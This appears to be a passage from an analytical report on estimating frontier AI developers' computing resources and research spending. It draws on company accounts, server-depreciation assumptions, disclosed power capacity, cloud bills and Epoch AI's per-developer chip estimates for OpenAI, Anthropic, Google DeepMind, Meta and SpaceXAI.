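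The AWS portion doesn't measure Amazon's own research either, because AWS rents out many of its chips. Epoch AI's figures suggest that Anthropic used more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, so Amazon's purchases may have contributed more to Claude than to any of Amazon's own models.

Amazon is the only one of the four companies whose income statement has no separate line for research and development. Its "technology and infrastructure" line, which came to $88.5 billion in 2024, combines the pay of research staff with the running costs and depreciation of servers and data centres. An extra $10 billion of depreciation on servers for cloud customers would raise the line by the same amount as an extra $10 billion spent on training models.

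*Missing R&D* (2015), by the accounting scholars Ping-Sheng Koh and David Reeb, shows why a forecaster should not enter zero for a company like this. Koh and Reeb used patent records to check US companies whose accounts gave no figure for research and development. About 10.5% of them had filed patents, 14 times the proportion among companies that reported zero. Investors and academics had often treated the two groups as the same.

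The patent evidence on companies that leave their research spending blank applies to Amazon only by analogy, because Amazon merges its research spending with other costs rather than leaving it out. Patents are also a weak test of work on AI models, since developers keep much of that work secret. Most companies that left the line blank had no patents, so a blank doesn't show that a company is investing. A forecaster needs other evidence, such as the models a company has released or the size of its computing clusters.

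### Meta's models and its advertising systems

Meta has no cloud business on the scale of the other three, but its capital expenditure still covers more than AI research. It also uses AI chips for the recommendation systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. These systems are large models, and Meta trains some of them on thousands of chips. Improving them raises advertising revenue without necessarily improving a general-purpose model.

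In early 2025 Meta said most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business rather than generative AI. We can't tell from this how Meta divides its AI chips, because capital expenditure also pays for other things. For example, if generative AI receives 45% of the total, its share of AI spending is also 45% if everything Meta buys is for AI, but 56% if a fifth of the total is for something else.

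Soon after making that statement, Meta began hiring heavily for its frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs. SemiAnalysis estimates that roughly half of the compute Meta added in 2025 went to the lab. Epoch AI puts the lab's share of Meta's total compute at 33% to 80%, a range it acknowledges is rough.

Products also compete for the laboratory's chips. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Meta has warned investors about the computing needs of Muse, its new AI agent app. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Until then, use of the app could account for most of any rise in Meta's AI spending.

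Meta's research and development expense includes research computing costs and pay. It also covers work on recommendation systems and on the headsets and glasses of the Reality Labs segment. The total is an upper limit on the model research expensed that year, provided that Meta records none of that research elsewhere, but it does not show how much of the total went to model research.

Meta's capital expenditure doesn't include some of its future capacity. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Its share of the construction cost is $8.2 billion, and its partners cover the other $32.8 billion.

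### The leading developers' share of the world's AI compute

The gap between hardware spending and frontier research also exists across the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. Installation takes time, so Epoch AI assumed that only chips sold at least one quarter earlier were running, which left 16 million in operation. A two-quarter delay would leave 12 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, or around 20–30% of the chips in operation.

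Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's compute. Epoch AI guessed that their frontier laboratories used roughly half of that, or about 15% of the world total. Adding the share of the other three gives 35–45%. Cloud companies also use chips to offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, which could add up to five more percentage points.

Epoch AI's conclusion is likely but not certain, because it depends on how Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI laboratories and other uses, which neither company discloses. If the other three laboratories had 25% of the world's compute, the Google and Meta laboratories would need three-quarters of their parents' chips to bring the five above half. If the other three had 30% and the cloud companies' use added 5%, the Google and Meta laboratories would need only about 45%.

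Companies may also use only part of their compute for research. Suppose the five had 45% of the world's AI compute and used half of it for research, the proportion Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025. Their research would then use 22.5% of the world's AI compute. A forecaster who treated all spending on AI hardware worldwide as the five companies' investment in capabilities would overstate that investment more than fourfold.

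Some of the remaining compute is relevant to progress. Smaller developers use some of it to train models, and others use it to run openly published models or work on biology, robotics and video. A forecaster interested in all AI research should count part of this compute, but not the compute used for recommendation systems or the everyday use of finished models.

Total hardware spending may also understate how fast the leaders are growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled each year. If the two largest developers started with 20% of that stock and kept growing at those rates, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Their growth would then have to slow to the industry's rate, unless the industry sped up. To sustain fourfold growth, capital expenditure would have to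 more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

### How assumed lifetimes change the yearly expense

Once a company has bought servers, the expense it reports each year depends on how long it expects to use them. The table shows depreciation on $60 billion of servers over three possible lifetimes, assuming they are worth nothing at the end.

| Assumed life | Years 1 to 3, each | Years 4 and 5, each | Year 6 | Total |
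|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $60 billion |
| Five years | $12 billion | $12 billion | 0 | $60 billion |
| Three years | $20 billion | 0 | 0 | $60 billion |

If the company pays $60 billion for servers that earn $15 billion a year before depreciation, it reports a profit of $5 billion a year when it depreciates them over six years. If it depreciates them over three years, it reports a loss of $5 billion a year for the first three years and a profit of $15 billion a year for the next three. The total profit over six years is $30 billion either way.

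When a company buys more servers each year, assuming a longer server life keeps its annual depreciation lower even in later years. If it buys $60 billion, $120 billion and $240 billion of servers in successive years, depreciation in the third year is $70 billion with a six-year life and $140 billion with a three-year life. The difference grows from $10 billion in the first year to $70 billion in the third.

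The choice of server life also affects reported research expense. If researchers use a third of the original $60 billion of servers, research expense includes $3.3 billion a year in depreciation on those servers with a six-year life, and $6.7 billion with a three-year life. A forecaster comparing two companies' research expenses could mistake this difference for a difference in research effort.

### The dispute over lifetimes

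Large technology companies have mostly lengthened the periods over which they depreciate servers. Microsoft went from four years to six in July 2022, and Alphabet made the same change in January 2023, which lowered its depreciation that year by $3.9 billion. Amazon moved from five years to six in 2024, then returned to five for some equipment a year later, citing the faster pace of AI development. Meta adopted five and a half years for most servers in January 2025 and expected this to lower its depreciation that year by $2.9 billion. Alphabet was still using six years in October 2026.

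Extending the estimated life of servers can lower depreciation expense abruptly because the change also applies to servers the company already owns. If a company depreciates $60 billion of servers evenly over four years, it charges $15 billion a year and has $30 billion left to charge after two years. If it then extends their total life to six years, it spreads that $30 billion over four more years, and the yearly expense falls to $7.5 billion.

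Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, criticized these assumptions on X in November 2025. He argued that Nvidia's chips have a product cycle of two to three years, so companies buying more of them should not be lengthening the useful lives they assume for their equipment. He estimated that the big cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, which would inflate 2028 profits by about 21% at Meta and about 27% at the cloud provider Oracle.

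Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they use them for that long. It said its A100 chips, launched in 2020, were still running at high utilisation. Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave, told CNBC that its A100s were fully booked and that it had rented a batch of H100s to a new customer at 95% of the original price. Both companies benefit if buyers believe chips last, while Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares.

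A new product reduces what an old chip can earn without making it worthless. Cottier and colleagues estimated that AI hardware loses about 28% of its value a year, which offers a rough comparison with the companies' accounts.

| Time since purchase | Estimated market value | Book value, six-year life | Book value, five-year life | Book value, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 72% | 83% | 80% | 67% |
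| Three years | 38% | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| Five years | 20% | 17% | 0 | 0 |

On these numbers, a six-year life understates depreciation in a chip's early years, and most of the chips that fast-growing companies own are that new. Burry is right about the direction of the error, but a three-year life would write off chips that still have more than a third of their value. Events since his post have favoured longer lives. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year because supply was tight. A glut would favour shorter lives, and older chips would probably lose customers first.

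The dispute doesn't change what the companies paid for their servers, so a forecaster who uses capital expenditure can mostly ignore it. Buildings are an exception, because their assumed life can affect whether a lease counts as capital expenditure. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, and expected this to move more of its future leases outside capital expenditure. One common test treats a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of the asset's remaining life. A 12-year lease covers 80% of a 15-year life but only 48% of a 25-year life. With the longer life, the lease becomes an operating lease, which Microsoft excludes from capital expenditure, unless another test makes it a finance lease.

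Microsoft lowered its expected capital expenditure for 2026 to about $175 billion because of this change, but its investment plans stayed the same and it lost no computing capacity. In October it cut the figure to $170 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which meant that some chips or buildings would arrive later than planned.

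## Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute each developer uses

The number of working chips doesn't depend on accounting choices such as the assumed life of a building, but outsiders usually have to estimate that number. The fullest public attempt is AI Chip Users, a set of models that Epoch AI released in September 2026. It covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

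Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts chips in H100 equivalents, based on their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. A developer "uses" a chip if the chip is running and available to that developer, even if the chip sometimes sits idle. As in Denain and Wu's study, the estimates come from many simulations with random inputs, and the table gives the medians.

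| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Power capacity that OpenAI estimated |
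| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Chip counts that SpaceX disclosed |

The 2025 column adds up to about 6.1 million, 4.2 times the 2024 total. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in the same year.

### OpenAI's fleet, estimated from its power capacity

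OpenAI is the only one of the five developers to have disclosed its capacity for several consecutive years. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by its chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), reports 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025.

Epoch AI adjusts the 1.9 gigawatts for rounding and for possible errors in OpenAI's own count. It also allows a 10% chance that the figure covers whole buildings, including cooling, rather than just the computing equipment. After these adjustments, its median estimate is 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291. If OpenAI meant whole buildings, its compute would be up to about 30% lower.

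The next step is to convert megawatts to chips. OpenAI relied almost entirely on Nvidia chips and mostly rented them for several years at a time, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling shortly before. A server uses about 1,275 watts for each H100 and 1,833 for each GB200, a newer chip that counts as 2.53 H100s. Other computing equipment adds around 14%, which brings the totals to 1,453 and 2,090 watts. By the end of 2025, the fleet had about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, for each chip of the GB200's generation, Blackwell. Each megawatt therefore supplied

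(1.48 × 1 + 1 × 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 0.001453 + 1 × 0.002090) ≈ 945 H100 equivalents

At 1,950 megawatts, that comes to 1.84 million. The full model also includes older A100 chips, which do less work per watt, and gives 1.74 million.

The compute estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips. The same 1,950 megawatts would power the equivalent of 1.34 million H100s if every chip were an H100 and 2.36 million if every chip were a GB200. Epoch AI can't observe OpenAI's mix directly, and the mix depends on how long new chips took to install. If installation took two quarters rather than one, fewer of the chips running in December 2025 were Blackwells.

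Better chips also mean that growth in power capacity understates growth in computing power. OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about 17-fold. Both figures are sensitive to rounding in the 2023 capacity. The disclosed 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so power capacity could have grown anywhere from less than 8-fold to almost 13-fold.

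### OpenAI's fleet, estimated from its cloud spending

Epoch AI's other method starts from press reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because spending was rising quickly, each year's total understates how much compute OpenAI was renting by December. Epoch AI therefore estimates the annual rate of spending at the end of the year and divides it by the price of renting one H100 equivalent for a year.

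This gives 1.64 million at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. If OpenAI's spending grew at a constant rate over the two years, it reached about $24 billion a year by December 2025, 50% more than the total for that year. With spending at that level, the estimate of 1.64 million implies a price of about $1.70 an hour.

The two results for 2025 differ by only 6%, which is good evidence for the size of the fleet because the methods share few assumptions. Both probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which could add as much as about 25%, and comparing the two results would not reveal that omission.

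The methods agree less well for the end of 2024. The power method gives 384,000 (interval 276,000 to 485,000), while the spending method gives 506,000 (interval 297,000 to 773,000). OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5x in 2025 by the power method and 3.2x by the spending method. Projecting those rates for two more years would give fleets that differ in size by a factor of almost two.

Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly and they need fewer assumptions. But if spending grew at a constant rate, OpenAI would have paid about $3 an hour per H100 equivalent for a fleet of 384,000 at the end of 2024, when one-year H100 rentals had fallen to the low $2s. The difference may be because OpenAI's spending rose later in 2025 than a constant rate implies, or because the reported bill included more than chip time.

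The spending method will be harder to use for 2026 because prices have changed so much. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October, and Epoch AI thinks the chips are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That is about $4.50 an hour for each H100 equivalent. An analyst who saw only the bill and assumed a price of $1.70 an hour would infer 740,000 H100 equivalents.

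OpenAI's plans raise the same problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that OpenAI's compute will more than triple, since newer chips do more work per dollar. But if OpenAI paid 30% more per unit of compute, in line with the rise in rental prices by May, the money would buy only about 2.4 times as much compute as in 2025. Long-term contracts at older prices would reduce that effect.

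### Anthropic at the end of 2024

There is no power figure for Anthropic in 2024, so Epoch AI uses spending alone. The Information reported that the company spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute that year and $6.8 billion in 2025. Constant growth between those totals would put the annual rate at about $4 billion when 2024 ended. Epoch AI thinks growth was probably faster later in 2025, which lowers the median to $3.58 billion. It assumes a price of $1.95 an hour, below the going rate for an H100, because Anthropic signs long contracts and uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. The calculation is

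$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100 equivalents

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000, and uncertainty about price accounts for much of that range. With the same spending, the estimate would be 271,000 at a price of $1.51 and 162,000 at $2.52. Using the total for 2024 instead of the year-end rate would give only 146,000.

Anthropic's prospectus supports Epoch AI's estimate of the spending rate. It reports compute and infrastructure spending of $7.33 billion in 2025, about three times the 2024 figure, according to Business Standard. It reports $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025. Interpolating between 2024 and that half-year gives an annual rate of roughly $3.8 billion at the end of 2024, about 5% above Epoch AI's median. The prospectus can't confirm the price, because it doesn't disclose how many chips the money paid for.

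### Why Anthropic's power and spending disagreed in 2025

Anthropic's reported spending in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but its estimated power capacity at the end of the year was about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI uses the power figure, 1.4 gigawatts, for its main estimate.

That figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, sent to investors in April 2026, according to Tae Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI was arguing that its infrastructure gave it a lasting lead (Quartz, 2026), so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Correcting for that bias would raise the estimate of Anthropic's power and widen the disagreement with its spending. OpenAI could also have made an honest mistake in either direction. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

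To convert power to compute, Epoch AI assumes that 52% of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that delivers about 754 H100 equivalents per megawatt. The Nvidia and Google chips in the rest of the fleet deliver about 977 per megawatt. Multiplying the average, 865, by the median power estimate of 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100 equivalents.

The assumed Trainium2 share implies that Anthropic was using about 820,000 of those chips at the end of 2025, which is consistent with its statement the following April that it used more than a million. Raising the assumed share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimated total by only 15%.

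Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the disagreement. The first is that Anthropic's growth came late in the year. The company's accounts support this, since 40% of its 2025 compute spending, or $2.95 billion by Sacra's figures, fell in the fourth quarter. If OpenAI's spending grew at a constant rate, it spent about $5.5 billion that quarter, and Anthropic spent about 54% as much.

Anthropic's estimated computing power was 68% of OpenAI's. Its power capacity was a larger share of OpenAI's, because Trainium2 does less work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

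The remaining gap, between 54% and 68%, would disappear if Anthropic paid about a fifth less than OpenAI for each H100 equivalent. This is plausible because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, though a cloud company would keep part of any such saving as profit.

Accounting differences could also help explain the gap, but the known one makes it harder to explain. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to sell Claude to their own customers, perhaps a tenth of its compute, while OpenAI didn't pay for Microsoft's equivalent. This should have made Anthropic's bill larger relative to OpenAI's. It also means the table understates OpenAI's lead. If the table counted this compute for both companies, Anthropic's total could be as little as 55% of OpenAI's.

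The power and spending figures are therefore compatible, but they don't confirm the memo. If Anthropic had only 1.1 gigawatts, its computing power would have been about 55% of OpenAI's, and it would not have needed a discount.

### Laboratories inside larger companies

Google and Meta own most of the chips their laboratories use, so Epoch AI starts from each parent's fleet and estimates the laboratory's share. For Google DeepMind, the calculation is

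running chips × (Cloud's share × DeepMind's part of Cloud + internal share × DeepMind's part of internal use)

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned chips equivalent to 4.98 million H100s at the end of 2025, of which 3.42 million were running. With the median for each share, this becomes

3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million

Google disclosed only the even split between Cloud and internal use, so Epoch AI had to infer DeepMind's part of each half. Business customers mostly use Gemini through Google Cloud, so Cloud's half includes some DeepMind compute. Epoch AI thinks this was less than 1 million of Cloud's roughly 2 million H100 equivalents, since Anthropic sold more to businesses and probably used less than 1 million for all its inference.

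DeepMind's share of the internal half is even less certain. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of all of Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. That would be 80% of the internal half, leaving a fifth for Gemini's consumer users, search, advertising and everything else. Epoch AI considers this hard to reconcile with Google's even split and uses a range of 40% to 80% for all of DeepMind's internal use, including inference.

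Google did not disclose DeepMind's share of its compute for 2024, so Epoch AI assumes that the share was between 25% and 75%, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". How much DeepMind's compute grew depends on that guess. The compute Google had in operation grew about 3.6x in 2025, so DeepMind's compute grew 3.6x if its share stayed the same, but 5.3x if its share rose from a third to a half.

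Meta had about 1.72 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assigns roughly half of them to Meta Superintelligence Labs. The only firm evidence for 2024 is a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta said it would use to train frontier models. That cluster alone would have been around 18% of the roughly 560,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Meta was running that year.

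Epoch AI's estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX disclosed how many chips it installed. The two Colossus sites had the equivalent of about 554,000 H100s by October 2025, and rented capacity probably added around 60,000. The main uncertainty is whether another 110,000 chips had begun to come online by 31 December, which Epoch AI considers one-in-three likely. The median estimate in Epoch AI's documentation, which accounts for this possibility, is 635,000, slightly above the 615,000 in its announcement.

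By mid-2026 the Colossus sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's rental left SpaceXAI with around 1.1 million of them, before Google's rental began in October.

### Data centres, chip sales and suppliers' filings

Large data centres are hard to hide, so Epoch AI also tracks them individually. It estimates each site's capacity from satellite images, building permits and company documents, looking especially for the large chillers that cool the chips. For Anthropic, these estimates provide a check that doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi had another 200,000 and probably served Anthropic too. Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere, so a total above 1 million H100 equivalents is believable.

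Adding up the visible sites usually gives too low a total. In late 2025 the 13 large American sites in the database held only about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025). Images also don't show who is using the chips.

Forecasts of when a site will be ready can err in the other direction. In the same release, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 gigawatt of total power in February 2026. SpaceX later reported 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March for both Colossus sites together. The first site accounted for more than 0.3 gigawatts of that, leaving less than 0.7 for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 could have met the forecast only if cooling and other overheads added more than 40% to the power its computers used.

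Chip sales data cover far more of the world's hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimates built from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports. Sales data show who bought the chips but not who used them. They also include chips that have not yet been installed, so Epoch AI assumes a delay between sale and use. CoreWeave, for instance, once took about three months to install hardware and later cut this to weeks.

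Applying one typical installation delay to every chip can overcorrect and undercount the chips in use. Suppose cumulative chip sales rise from 6 million to 18 million in a year, and two-thirds of chips wait a year for installation while the rest are used immediately. An analyst who assumes a one-year delay for every chip would count 6 million in use. The true number is 10 million, because 4 million of the 12 million chips sold that year are already running.

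Assigning chips to owners also causes errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category in its ownership estimates. This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100 equivalents, or 5%.

Suppliers' filings can put an upper limit on what a developer spends on rented compute. Meta signed a cloud contract with CoreWeave worth about $2.3 billion a year once fully running. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave reported roughly $2 billion in revenue and only two customers that each accounted for more than 10% of it. Epoch AI is almost certain that those two were Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying at most about $800 million a year at that point, around a third of the contract's full rate, so an estimate based on the announced contract would have overstated Meta's rented compute.

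Cape Fear Advisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Google and Amazon include their Anthropic deals only within larger totals in their filings, while SpaceX lists its smaller agreement separately. Adding up the contracts that suppliers name would therefore leave out the two largest.

### Dividing the total between research and inference

Power use, cloud bills and satellite images all measure total capacity. If a developer doubles its number of chips while the share used for research falls from 60% to 40%, its research compute grows by only a third. To detect such a change, an outsider needs accounts, leaks or assumptions about how the developer uses its chips.

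Epoch AI estimates that research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024. The estimate relies on reported spending of $16.3 billion, about $8 billion of which went to research. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would be around 870,000 H100 equivalents.

OpenAI's audited accounts suggest that research used more than half of its compute. If the $10.59 billion that Microsoft charged to the research line was all for research compute, and the whole compute bill was $16.3 billion, research accounted for at least 65% of the bill. At that share, OpenAI would have had about 1.13 million H100 equivalents for research, 30% more than under an even split. But the accounts may count some of ChatGPT's running costs as research, so an even split remains possible.

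Shares of spending only approximate shares of chips. In August 2025, long-term contracts cost between $1.30 and $1.60 an hour for each H100 equivalent, depending on the type of chip. If research took half the money and used only the most expensive chips, while inference used only the cheapest, research would have had about 45% of the compute.

Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's reported 2025 spending assigns 60% to research. Applying that share to Anthropic's estimated fleet gives about 720,000 H100 equivalents. Tom's Hardware calculated a share of at least 66% for the first half of 2026, but that figure also includes staff use of Claude. The prospectus gives no power capacity or breakdown by chip type, so outsiders still can't use it to check a fleet estimate for 2026.

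Google's accounts are weaker evidence of DeepMind's compute. Epoch AI thinks Google pays less than $1 an hour for each H100 equivalent because of its cost advantages. If half of the $16.8 billion that Alphabet charged to shared activities in 2025 was spent on compute at $1 an hour, it would have paid for about 960,000 H100 equivalents throughout the year. A lower price would imply a total above 1 million, which Epoch AI suspects may be too high. On these figures, DeepMind could have had either more or less research compute than OpenAI, depending mainly on how each company divided its chips.
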